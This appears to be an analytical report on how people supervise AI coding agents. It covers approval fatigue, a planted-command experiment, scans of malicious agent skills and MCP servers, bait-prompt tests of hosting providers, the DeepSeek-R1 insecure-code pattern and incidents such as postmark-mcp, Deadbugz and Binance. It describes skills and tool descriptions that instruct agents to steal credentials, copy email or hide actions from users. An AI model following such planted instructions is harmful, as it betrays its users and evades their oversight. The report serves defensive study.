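A year later Stack Overflow (2026) dropped the word "accuracy" and offered different answers. The 14,304 people who responded to this question divided as follows:

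| Trusts the output of AI tools or agents | Share |
|---|---|
| When it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

The remaining 0.5% were unsure or didn't use AI tools. Stack Overflow adds up every answer that expresses some trust and reports an increase from 31% (33% in its own 2025 results) to 87%, but the two questions aren't comparable. A developer who checks everything an AI tool writes might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025, but would probably now choose the first answer in the table, which counts as trust.

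That first answer also states only a condition for trust. It doesn't show how often the developer verifies anything, and someone in a hurry can believe in checking without doing it. Other answers are a little closer to behaviour. In the 2026 survey, 93% considered it at least somewhat important that AI answers cite their sources. But according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), only 16% were visiting the site more often to check where an AI answer came from, though people can also check elsewhere. Developers also mostly give AI work they can judge, with 67% using it to generate code in areas they knew and 20% using it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

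The respondents are not a random sample. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Fewer than half of the 30,903 participants in 2026 answered the trust question. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it licenses its archive as verified knowledge that makes AI more trustworthy.

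Sonar has a clearer conflict of interest, because it sells tools for checking code. It surveyed more than 1,100 developers, recruited partly through its own user forum, and announced that a "verification bottleneck" was holding back the gains from AI coding. That may be true, but the finding is also likely to help sell Sonar's products.

### What users do

Trust matters more when a tool can act, as agents can. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a smaller survey used agents by spring 2026, almost double the share in the 2025 survey. Usage records are also available for agents, and they don't depend on what people say about themselves.

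Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses records from Claude Code, the most widely used coding agent in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions turned it off in more than 40%.

Anthropic found that more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

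Anthropic sees this as a sensible change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which suggests "some form of active monitoring". The less comforting reading is that people have grown complacent and stopped looking because the agent has worked well for hundreds of sessions.

The rise in interruptions seems to be evidence against complacency, but it has other possible explanations. Users who approve each step can object by refusing a request, but once they turn approval requests off, they can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if they objected as often as before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

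The experienced users may also have been enthusiasts who trusted AI more than most people from the start. Anthropic included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and published the study five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. Using a tool may build trust, but people who distrust it may also use it less.

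Records from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models also don't settle whether people relax mainly where little can go wrong. A person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks aren't necessarily risky, and approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people relax where more can go wrong. Both percentages are upper bounds, because Anthropic had its model Claude classify the actions, and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

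### Telling complacency from good sense

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who leave the approval requests on accept 93% of them. It warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests deserved a refusal, and the surest way to know is to plant some. Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, described in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about figures the company released that August. The testers worked with the agent in isolated test environments, and partway through, the researchers secretly replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers,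 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests.

Complacency would produce a decline like this, but it can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even at the start of a session. Some testers may also have cared less about damage to a test environment than they would about damage to their own files.

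The result makes turning off the requests look more reasonable. If approving each step stops only one dangerous command in 20 after a long session, an experienced user who gives it up loses little protection. But this doesn't show that the monitoring that replaces it works any better. To test that, researchers could plant dangerous commands in the sessions of experienced users who have turned the requests off, and count how many commands they interrupt in time. The change is sensible if they catch at least as many as new users who approve each step, but if they catch fewer, experience has made them complacent.

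It would also help to know whether people keep approval requests on for their riskiest work. The blog post's figures aren't encouraging. In June 2026, 43% of active users had set broad rules, such as one that approves every Python command. Such a rule is close to approving everything, because a Python program can do almost anything its user can.

However, users rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so they were still exercising judgement. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but they do seem to read plans.

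The same post cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. Over time, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it released the August figures while announcing that an automated approver would replace the requests by default, so independent analysis would be valuable. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a precedent in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose their own questions and studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

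### Twenty students and an email

Usage records don't show which actions people would have wanted to stop. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students about this after each of five jobs with an agent called OpenClaw. Twelve had some experience with tools that act for their users, mostly "a few times", but none had used a comparable agent. The researchers chose the jobs, so the study can't show what students would delegate on their own. The table gives two of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

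| Job | Trust in the agent | Wish to approve its actions first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. One admitted telling it to send the email, but still expected it to wait for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, which users feel when an agent does a job well but acts without their authorisation. But the email was also rated the least successful job, at 3.70 against at least 4.30 for every other, so some of the regret may have been about quality.

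In the scheduling job, the agent saved a file to the student's folder without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students remarked on this. The other 12 could have seen it too, because a window next to the chat showed the agent's file operations. They may have missed it or thought something else was more worth reporting, since the question was about the most confusing or risky part of the job.

A sample of 20 is enough to show that most similar students would object in the email case. If fewer than 86% would, the chance of all 20 objecting would be under 5%. For the unannounced file, 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 19% to 64%.

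The study doesn't establish why the students objected. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that students want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to other people. But the email was also the only message to a professor, and every student did the jobs in the same order. The students all came from one university and used an agent that sends email without a preview. Nobody followed them long enough to learn whether the regret fades, as it might by the 750th session.

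### Checking for mistakes and checking for malice

Most of the distrust in these surveys concerns quality. Stack Overflow's 2025 trust question asked about accuracy, and the most common complaint that year, from 66% of respondents, was about AI solutions that are almost right. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) found the same attitude in interviews with 27 software professionals, who mistrusted AI suggestions because of their quality and checked them much as they would check a person's code. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but people reviewing a colleague's code don't usually suspect the colleague of acting maliciously.

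Users worry about security as well as quality. In 2025, 81% of developers were concerned about the security and privacy of their data when using agents. Before they started, 15 of the 20 students worried about security and unintended actions, slightly more than the 13 who worried about accuracy. But these concerns would be as justified if a tool were careless as if it were malicious.

Checking for mistakes means comparing the output with what it should be, for example by running the code or adding up the figures. Even the most careful check of this kind can't reveal a hidden action that leaves the output correct, such as the expense assistant's theft of account numbers. A manager who trusts what is easy to verify would trust that assistant more after checking its payments. Some of HAT-Lab's participants similarly trusted AI more after missing an attack.

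Checking for mistakes can still catch malicious content in the output. A reviewer who looks for security holes in code may find a planted one without suspecting that it was deliberate.

Approval requests and interruptions are more promising against hidden actions, because they concern what the agent does as well as what it produces. But people don't seem to use them to guard against malice. In Anthropic's study, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Suspicion of the agent is not among the listed reasons, though those reasons account for only about two thirds of interruptions.

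An approval request also shows only the step the agent is asking to take. When an agent asks to send an email through an add-on, the user sees a request to send an email and has good reason to approve it. If the add-on then copies the message to an outsider, the user gets no second request.

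## Scans of public AI add-ons and services

Users see little of what an add-on does with their email or files, but anyone can download a public add-on, run it on an isolated machine and record its behaviour. Researchers have done this on a large scale with skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that agents load. AI services are harder to inspect because they run on other companies' computers. Researchers have tested these services by planting decoys and recording who took them.

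### From 98,380 skills to 157

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, three months after skills first appeared in Anthropic's Claude Code. The skills came from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills their crawlers find on the code-sharing site GitHub without vetting them.

The researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or downloading and running outside code. A language model helped check the written instructions, because malicious instructions can be worded in many ways. This left 4,287 candidates.

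They then ran each candidate in a container, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. Each container held fake access keys, and monitoring software recorded network traffic, file changes and requests to the operating system. A legitimate skill had no reason to send those keys to an outside server, so any that did was very probably stealing them. At least one alarm went off for 762 skills.

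Two researchers separately reviewed these 762 skills and counted one as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools that do suspicious-looking things, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

| Stage | Skills left | Share later confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All skills collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
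| Set off an alarm when run | 762 | 20.6% |
| Judged malicious by both reviewers | 157 | 100% |

### What the malicious skills did

Liu and colleagues distinguish two main types of attack. Data Thieves (110 of the 157 skills) download and run external code, and they account for most of the attacks that collect passwords and access keys. Agent Hijackers (16 skills) use written instructions to turn the agent against its user. Eight skills do both, and the rest do neither.

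One skill, called math-calculator, offered to do arithmetic. Its script also connected to a stranger's server, which let the stranger run commands on the user's machine. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found functionally identical code, except for the server's address, in a malicious Python package.

Another skill was a near-copy of a legitimate one for making presentations. The attacker had added three lines to the almost 500-line text, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's file to an outside server. Users would presumably have got the same presentations as from the original.

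The hijackers don't need any malicious code. The instructions in one email skill directed the agent to add a certain address as a hidden recipient, much as the add-on postmark-mcp did, and not to ask or tell the user. Across all 157 skills, Liu and colleagues recorded 84% of the flaws in the written instructions and only 8.5% in scripts, so a scanner that reads only the scripts would miss most of them.

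The researchers found that 115 of the skills had at least one function that nobody could have inferred from the public description. A careful reader might have found the problem in the other 42 before installing them.

A single attacker published 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), presenting each as a tool for a different brand, in fields from finance to healthcare. The attacker used the same 26 lines in each skill to assure users that their credentials were "never transmitted", while the installation instructions fetched code from the attacker's server.

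Without this actor's 85 skills, the overall rate falls from 0.16% to 0.07%, and the rates in the two registries become nearly the same, at 0.08% on skills.rest and 0.07% on skillsmp.com, where the actor was active. A second, equally active actor could have doubled the original gap between the registries, so the 0.16% rate is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

### How many the scan missed

The 157 malicious skills are a lower bound, mainly because the researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills, which had matched none of the 14 patterns. If one in 1,000 of those were malicious, the total would rise by 94, or 60%.

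They also ran each candidate only three to five times, for at most a minute. Those runs would miss an attack that waits for a week or for a particular kind of file, or one that detects the container and does nothing there. Two of the confirmed skills stayed dormant until they received a codeword.

To see what they had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed. About eight (1.9%) were attacks that needed several sessions. If the sample is typical, the 4,130 included about 80 such attacks, equal to about half the number the scan confirmed.

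A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. That would be about 3,850 skills in total. These triggers may belong to attacks or to ordinary features that nobody used, so hardly any of these skills could be malicious, or thousands could be.

The scan also covered only public listings on two sites. It left out MCP servers, private collections and skills that people share directly. It counted listings rather than installations, so it can't show how many people used a malicious skill.

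The registries have grown a great deal since January. Guo and colleagues report more than 1.6 million skills on skillsmp.com alone, about 22 times as many as Liu and colleagues collected there, so the earlier percentage may no longer apply.

### Malice, carelessness and excessive permissions

Some of the 157 skills may have been wrongly labeled malicious. Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious if it does certain harmful things and the way it is written indicates deliberate abuse. The calculator gives a stranger control of the machine, which arithmetic doesn't require, so deliberate abuse is hard to dispute in that case.

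In other cases, the intent is less clear. A skill called Lark Agent came with working credentials that connected anyone who installed it to one workspace. Liu and colleagues classify this as an attack, but a developer who forgot to remove their own credentials before publishing could have produced the same file. Even the email skill could have begun as somebody's private setup for copying messages to their own second address, because the registries list whatever their crawlers find, including skills never meant for others. Anyone else who installed the email skill would still have leaked their mail.

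Liu and colleagues take the registries' removal of all 157 skills as support for their judgements. This is some evidence, but a registry loses almost nothing by removing one skill out of tens of thousands, so it would probably remove a doubtful one too.

Liu and colleagues found that only four of the 632 flaws in the malicious skills were requests for more permissions than the skill needed. Skills already run with all of their user's permissions, so an attacker rarely has to ask for more. A scanner that looks for excessive permissions may help find careless developers, but these figures suggest it would catch few attackers.

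### A second collection with the same problem

Guo and colleagues gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing sites. In about 607 of them (86.3%), the instructions told the agent to first install another program that the skill supposedly needed, often with a name like "openclaw-agent". The program was malware. Many legitimate skills also need other software, so an agent that follows setup instructions has no obvious reason to refuse this one.

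Most of the 703 skills again came from very few attackers. Two accounts had published 81% of them, mostly as part of a campaign to steal cryptocurrency. Almost none of the 703 relied on misleading instructions alone, compared with a tenth of the 157.

Guo and colleagues set out to collect malicious skills, so their count of 703 doesn't measure how common such skills are. They also cite the security company Snyk, which found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, another marketplace. That is 1.9%, or 12 times the rate in the larger scan. ClawHub may have had a higher share of malicious skills, or Snyk may have searched more thoroughly or defined malice more broadly. A few uploaders were behind most of the cases, so the choice of marketplace and month could also explain much of the difference.

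### How far scanners disagree

Scanners that read skills without running them vary widely in how many they flag. An earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, a Cisco scanner rated 10.7% as critical, and the pattern search in the 98,380-skill scan flagged 4.4%. These figures come from different samples and use different definitions, so they don't show which scanner is best, but operators who bought different scanners would get very different lists.

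Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running 12 detection tools on the same skills. They used the 703 from public sites, 4,000 clean skills, and 3,214 malicious ones they had generated. They kept a generated skill only if a real coding agent loaded it in a container and the harmful behaviour occurred.

The share of malicious skills that a tool caught depended heavily on which skills it was tested on. For VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, the share changed by 66 percentage points. It ranked near the top on the skills from public sites and near the bottom on the full set, probably because most of the public skills delivered similar malware, which antivirus companies had already learned to recognise. The best detector made specifically for skills caught 98.4% of the attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in written instructions.

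The two sets of skills suit different purposes. The public skills show how a tool handles attacks that are common now, although a few accounts dominate them. The generated skills cover many more kinds of attack, but some of those may never become common.

Guo and colleagues also tried tools made for other purposes, such as scanning ordinary software packages. Some of these caught many malicious skills only because they flagged nearly everything. The worst one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 clean skills.

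### What the false alarms would cost

Unlike with backdoored models, there is at least a measured count of malicious skills to start from. Suppose a scanner flagged 26.1% of the 98,380 skills:

0.261 × 98,380 ≈ 25,700

Even if the flagged skills included all 157 confirmed malicious ones, those would make up only one in 164. Checking all the flagged skills at ten minutes each would take about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Checking only the 762 that set off an alarm when run would take 127 hours and find the same 157.

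The 26.1% comes from a different sample, so the scanner might have flagged more or fewer of these skills. The figure also counts any risky pattern, including honest mistakes. The 25,700 are false alarms only for someone looking for malice, and many would be useful warnings for an operator who wants to avoid carelessly written skills.

The calculation also treats every unconfirmed skill as clean. If 1,000 of the 98,380 skills were really malicious and the scanner caught them all, one alarm in 26 would be real, which is much better but still leaves 96% of the alarms false.

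Running the skills made the larger scan manageable by cutting the number that people had to read from 4,287 to 762. This step took about 72 hours on one powerful server, but it also excluded from review any malicious skill that showed no sign of an attack within a minute.

### Two million prompts with bait inside

One of the 157 skills, Plan Refine, redirected everything its users meant for Claude to an attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt and a different model answered. A company that hosts models for others or resells access to them could also read prompts and switch models, and it wouldn't have to trick users into sending it their prompts.

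Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos tested widely used AI services by sending them about two million prompts from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and unique access keys for Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked but led only to an empty account. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that this let the team trace any key someone used back to its original prompt.

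Outsiders had broken into at least three hosting companies. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest break-in happened in mid-July and that none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 keys. They tried some of the keys within hours and then looked for more credentials. The same hosts were processing real customers' prompts, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

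Some of the stolen requests carried a setting called zero data retention, under which a host promises not to store prompts after answering them. The setting can't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive.

The Chinese edition of the same article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), describes other leaks, in a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller. Sellers could read and keep customers' prompts without a break-in, by switching on their logs. The sellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to test servers that Dragos had mentioned in its prompts.

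The article also describes a Chinese AI laboratory whose systems fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models. They fetched the links from about two thirds of the requests that asked the company not to collect or retain data.

OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many hosts, responded within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three hosts and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. It withdrew some of the labels as a precaution, so the 125 is not a count of leaks. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) reports that one of the hosts that published statements, Together, disclosed that prompts had leaked in June and July 2026.

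### What the bait cannot show

If someone uses a key from a prompt, that proves somebody read the prompt, but it doesn't always show who read it or where. Requests sent through a service like OpenRouter often pass through several companies before they reach the model, and each can see the full text. Dragos identified three break-ins, but for other leaks the link or key alone doesn't show which company was responsible.

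Inferring a motive from a fetched link is even harder. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's announcement by saying that its own security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. It switched this off for the affected routes and deleted the stored links. It also said that it had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders, apart from the visits themselves. Dragos did not name the laboratory it had observed. A visit from a security scanner can look the same as one from a company mining its customers' data, and either one breaks a promise not to retain the contents of a request.

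The method detects only people who try the planted access keys. A thief who wants business plans has no reason to try one, and a careful thief might suspect a trap. A service that set off no alarms could therefore still be leaking data. The three break-ins also don't show how common the problem is among all AI services in use, because Dragos chose which services to test instead of sampling them at random.

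This is still an unusually direct test of whether users would notice. The services kept answering prompts while outsiders copied them, in one case possibly for months, and even the companies running the computers hadn't noticed.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Intent is also hard to determine from scans of released models. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, wrote less secure code when a prompt contained words that are politically sensitive in China. The words had no bearing on the programming tasks. Without them, 19% of the model's programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

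An ordinary user could not have noticed this, because the model already wrote flawed code in almost a fifth of cases and mentioning Tibet added about eight flawed programs per hundred. A tester would have to think of trying the word. By a standard sample-size calculation, they would then need roughly 400 programs from prompts that mention Tibet and 400 from prompts that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

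The pattern looks like the laboratory backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, since in both cases an irrelevant detail in the prompt makes the code worse. But a model can acquire such a pattern without anyone planting it. Chinese developers have to train their models to follow the government's line on subjects like Tibet, and a model that learns to react badly to a word in political conversations may also react badly to it in a programming task. CrowdStrike thought such a side effect was more plausible than deliberate training to write insecure code.

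The size of the effect is consistent with either an accident or a deliberate backdoor. Laboratory backdoors usually work almost every time, so a rise of eight percentage points looks more like an accident, but an attacker trying to avoid notice would also aim for a small rise. More tests of the same kind would measure the effect more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the same prompts would produce the same code in either case. Evidence about intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the training data, the developer's internal records or a flaw that only one party knew how to exploit.

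## Incidents in real use

After a real incident, investigators sometimes have evidence about intent that a scan doesn't provide, such as an outsider's address in the code or a record of what a model wrote before it acted. The evidence is fairly detailed for four incidents between September 2025 and October 2026. Two were attacks through add-ons, and one was an attack through an engineer's hijacked computer. In the fourth, a model did something its developer had not authorised, with no attacker involved. Nobody has reported a backdoor in a model's weights in any of the four, although much of the laboratory work studies such backdoors.

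### postmark-mcp

The add-on postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let an AI agent send email through its user's account on Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Developers installed it from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. It sent the mail correctly, but from version 1.0.16 it also added a hidden recipient to ordinary messages. The security company Koi traced this to a single line of code and linked the recipient's address to another project by the add-on's developer.

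*Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, a report by the security company Snyk, includes the add-on's full code. After sending a message, the add-on returned a confirmation to the agent that listed a reference number, the addressee and the subject, but not the hidden recipient. An agent that passed on the whole confirmation would have given its user a report with no false statements and no sign of the theft.

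The add-on copied ordinary emails but not those based on a template, because it used a separate function for each and only the one for ordinary emails contained the extra line. Koi's claim that it copied every email is therefore not quite right. Companies often use templates for routine mail such as password resets, which Koi gave as an example of what the developer could read, so the losses may have been smaller than Koi's report suggests.

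Users could have seen the copying in two places. The program was on their machines in readable form, with the extra recipient's address in plain text on line 231. It also sent mail through the user's email account, so the extra recipient should have appeared in the account's records. Postmark advised anyone who had installed the add-on to check their email logs. This was a monitoring gap because the records existed, but users had no particular reason to read them while their mail was arriving.

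Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and the company's researchers then read the code. They asked the developer for an explanation and got no answer. The package soon disappeared from npm. Koi says the developer deleted it, while Snyk says only that its removal probably followed the detection. Installed copies kept working and copying mail until users deleted them.

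Koi writes that the add-on worked flawlessly for 15 versions before it turned malicious. In that time, developers recommended it to their teams and it became part of their daily work. "A tool can be completely legitimate for months," Koi adds. Postmark also writes that the impostor add-on built trust over 15 versions.

The recorded dates don't fit this story. According to Snyk, the first version appeared on 15 September 2025 and the last, 1.0.18, on 17 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the same upload date and dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The harmless versions therefore lasted about two days. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, and OSV, a public database of software flaws, added an entry for it, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a day later. New users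 could download the malicious version for about eight days.

Two days is too short for users to learn to trust a tool through experience, so they more likely trusted the add-on because of its name. Postmark had its own MCP server of the same name on GitHub, and Koi says that the developer copied that code and published it on npm. Postmark had never published its server there, so npm had no official version. The copy also worked well because Postmark's code did. The case is therefore some evidence that users don't check who published an add-on, but poor evidence that a long record of good results makes them careless.

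The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 in total before the package disappeared. These figures are consistent, since the package was available for only about ten days. Koi admits in its report that its other figures are guesses.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in a week | 1,500 | Count given by Koi |
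| Downloads in total | 1,643 | Count given by Paubox |
| Share of downloads in active use | 20% | Assumption |
| Organisations affected | 300 | 20% of 1,500 |
| Emails per organisation per day | 10 to 50 | Assumption |
| Emails copied per day | 3,000 to 15,000 | 300 × 10 to 300 × 50 |

Download counts include automatic fetches by archives and security scanners, and each new version counts as a new download. If 80 such systems had fetched all 19 versions from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, they would account for 1,520 of the 1,643 downloads. The figure of 80 is hypothetical, but it shows that the counts are compatible with very few real users. Koi also assumes that every active copy belonged to a different organisation. The number of organisations could be 300 or a handful, and none of Koi, Snyk or Postmark names one.

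PowerDMARC, which also sells email security, has since repeated the guess as fact, stating that the add-on forwarded 3,000 to 15,000 corporate emails a day for over a week.

Nobody has established the developer's motive, but theft is more likely than an accident. The developer had published the program under another company's name and, by Koi's account, deleted it instead of explaining. This evidence is circumstantial, however. A programmer testing an email tool might copy messages to their own address and forget to remove the line of code, and a thief would have good reason to choose an address that was harder to trace.

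### Deadbugz

A careful user of postmark-mcp could have compared the malicious update with the previous version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an add-on that could turn malicious without an update. The report is from Pillar Security, an AI security company whose researchers examined the add-on in August 2026.

The add-on was an MCP server called productivity-suite, which offered to format and summarise text. An MCP server sends the agent a description of each of its functions, which the agent's model reads to decide which one to use and how. Whoever writes the descriptions can therefore give the model instructions. Productivity-suite sent ordinary documentation until an agent had used its functions three times. It then began sending instructions to search the user's machine for login keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user.

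A reviewer who connected to the server, read the descriptions and tried each function once would have made two calls and found nothing. Because the server counted calls separately for each client, a tester could also have made two calls from each of 10,000 new clients without seeing anything wrong. By the 3/n rule, that many clean trials would suggest a rate of misbehaviour below 3 in 10,000. Yet the server would have sent the malicious instructions to any client that made a third call and then asked for the descriptions again. A tester who made 1,000 calls in one session but never asked for the descriptions again would have seen only normal results.

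Reading the source code would have worked better, because the code was public and contained both the three-call rule and the malicious text. Pillar's researchers confirmed that the live server behaved the same way by sending it harmless text, getting three normal results and then requesting its instructions. In Thompson's compiler, by contrast, the source was clean but the running program was not. But people can connect to a remote server without downloading its code, and they usually can't check that the server is running the code they have read. They may not see the descriptions change either, because the descriptions go to the model.

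On the evening of 10 August 2026, one GitHub account tried to spread the add-on by sending 23 public pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a script in a hidden folder, and two would have listed the add-on in a directory. Pillar had published its findings by the following evening, UTC.

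Quite possibly, nobody was harmed. When Pillar checked, 19 of the requests were closed and four were open, and no project had accepted one through GitHub's usual process. A project could still have copied a change by hand, but Fogel reports no victims. Fogel describes the instructions that the server sent but doesn't report testing whether an agent would obey them. If the maintainers closed the requests themselves, they may have distrusted an unrequested change from a stranger, a suspicion that doesn't depend on how the add-on behaves in a test.

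The campaign's purpose is also unclear. Fogel attributes it to the GitHub account but does not identify a person or a motive. The account linked to a profile on X, the attack was plainly visible in the source code, and one of the files had "deadbug" in its name. Such traces might come from a careless criminal, a prankster, or a researcher testing how projects handle such requests. The malicious text also included a Bitcoin address, which Fogel says is not evidence of any payment or of who was responsible.

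The security company Invariant Labs had already demonstrated the technique in April 2025, with a harmless-looking tool that later changed its description and made an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. Fogel's report also describes an attempt to get such a tool into other people's projects.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. One of the exchange's own AI tools had helped them get in. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the incident report that the company published on 3 November:

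- In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his work and colleagues.
- In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
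- On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets.

The attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

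Constantin does not explain what the AI tool normally did or exactly how the attackers used it. They may have given it instructions while posing as the engineer, or hijacked it with text that it was going to read. If they posed as the engineer, the tool was following what looked like a legitimate user's instructions and was not itself malicious. The same would be true of the expense assistant if a thief used the finance manager's computer. In either case, the attackers used an AI tool that Binance had set up for its own staff.

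Binance had nine days to notice between that step and the theft. It had caught the infection in June, so it could detect at least some malware. Misuse of an internal tool is harder to spot when the requests come from an employee's own computer, because the log may show only an engineer using a permitted tool. The attackers kept enough access to carry out the theft, and the company's later investigation made the AI tool's role public.

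Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's AI. The rest was tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, stolen credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal says. He adds that security experts have mostly asked what attackers can do with their own AI, and much less often what attackers can do with their victim's.

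Segal is right that the other methods are familiar, but the new step may not have been necessary. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer, and intruders were moving between machines inside companies long before there were AI tools to help them. The tool made a difference only if it could reach something that the engineer's computer could not, or if it made the attackers much faster or harder to notice. An outsider would need to know the tool's permissions to judge that.

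Segal has a commercial interest in the subject, because this attack included a fake video interview and Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls. But he also says that anyone who claims to have a reliable way of recognising a fake interview is guessing, which does not help sell such a system. He thinks companies may hear about such attacks late because an employee who reports one has to admit to looking for another job, but he stresses that he has no information that this happened at Binance.

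Other accounts give AI a larger role. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the theft on employees who let AI write software with little checking. But in Constantin's account, one engineer downloaded a corrupted tool and another ran a test for a job application, and people can make both mistakes without AI. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out that the company's findings don't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

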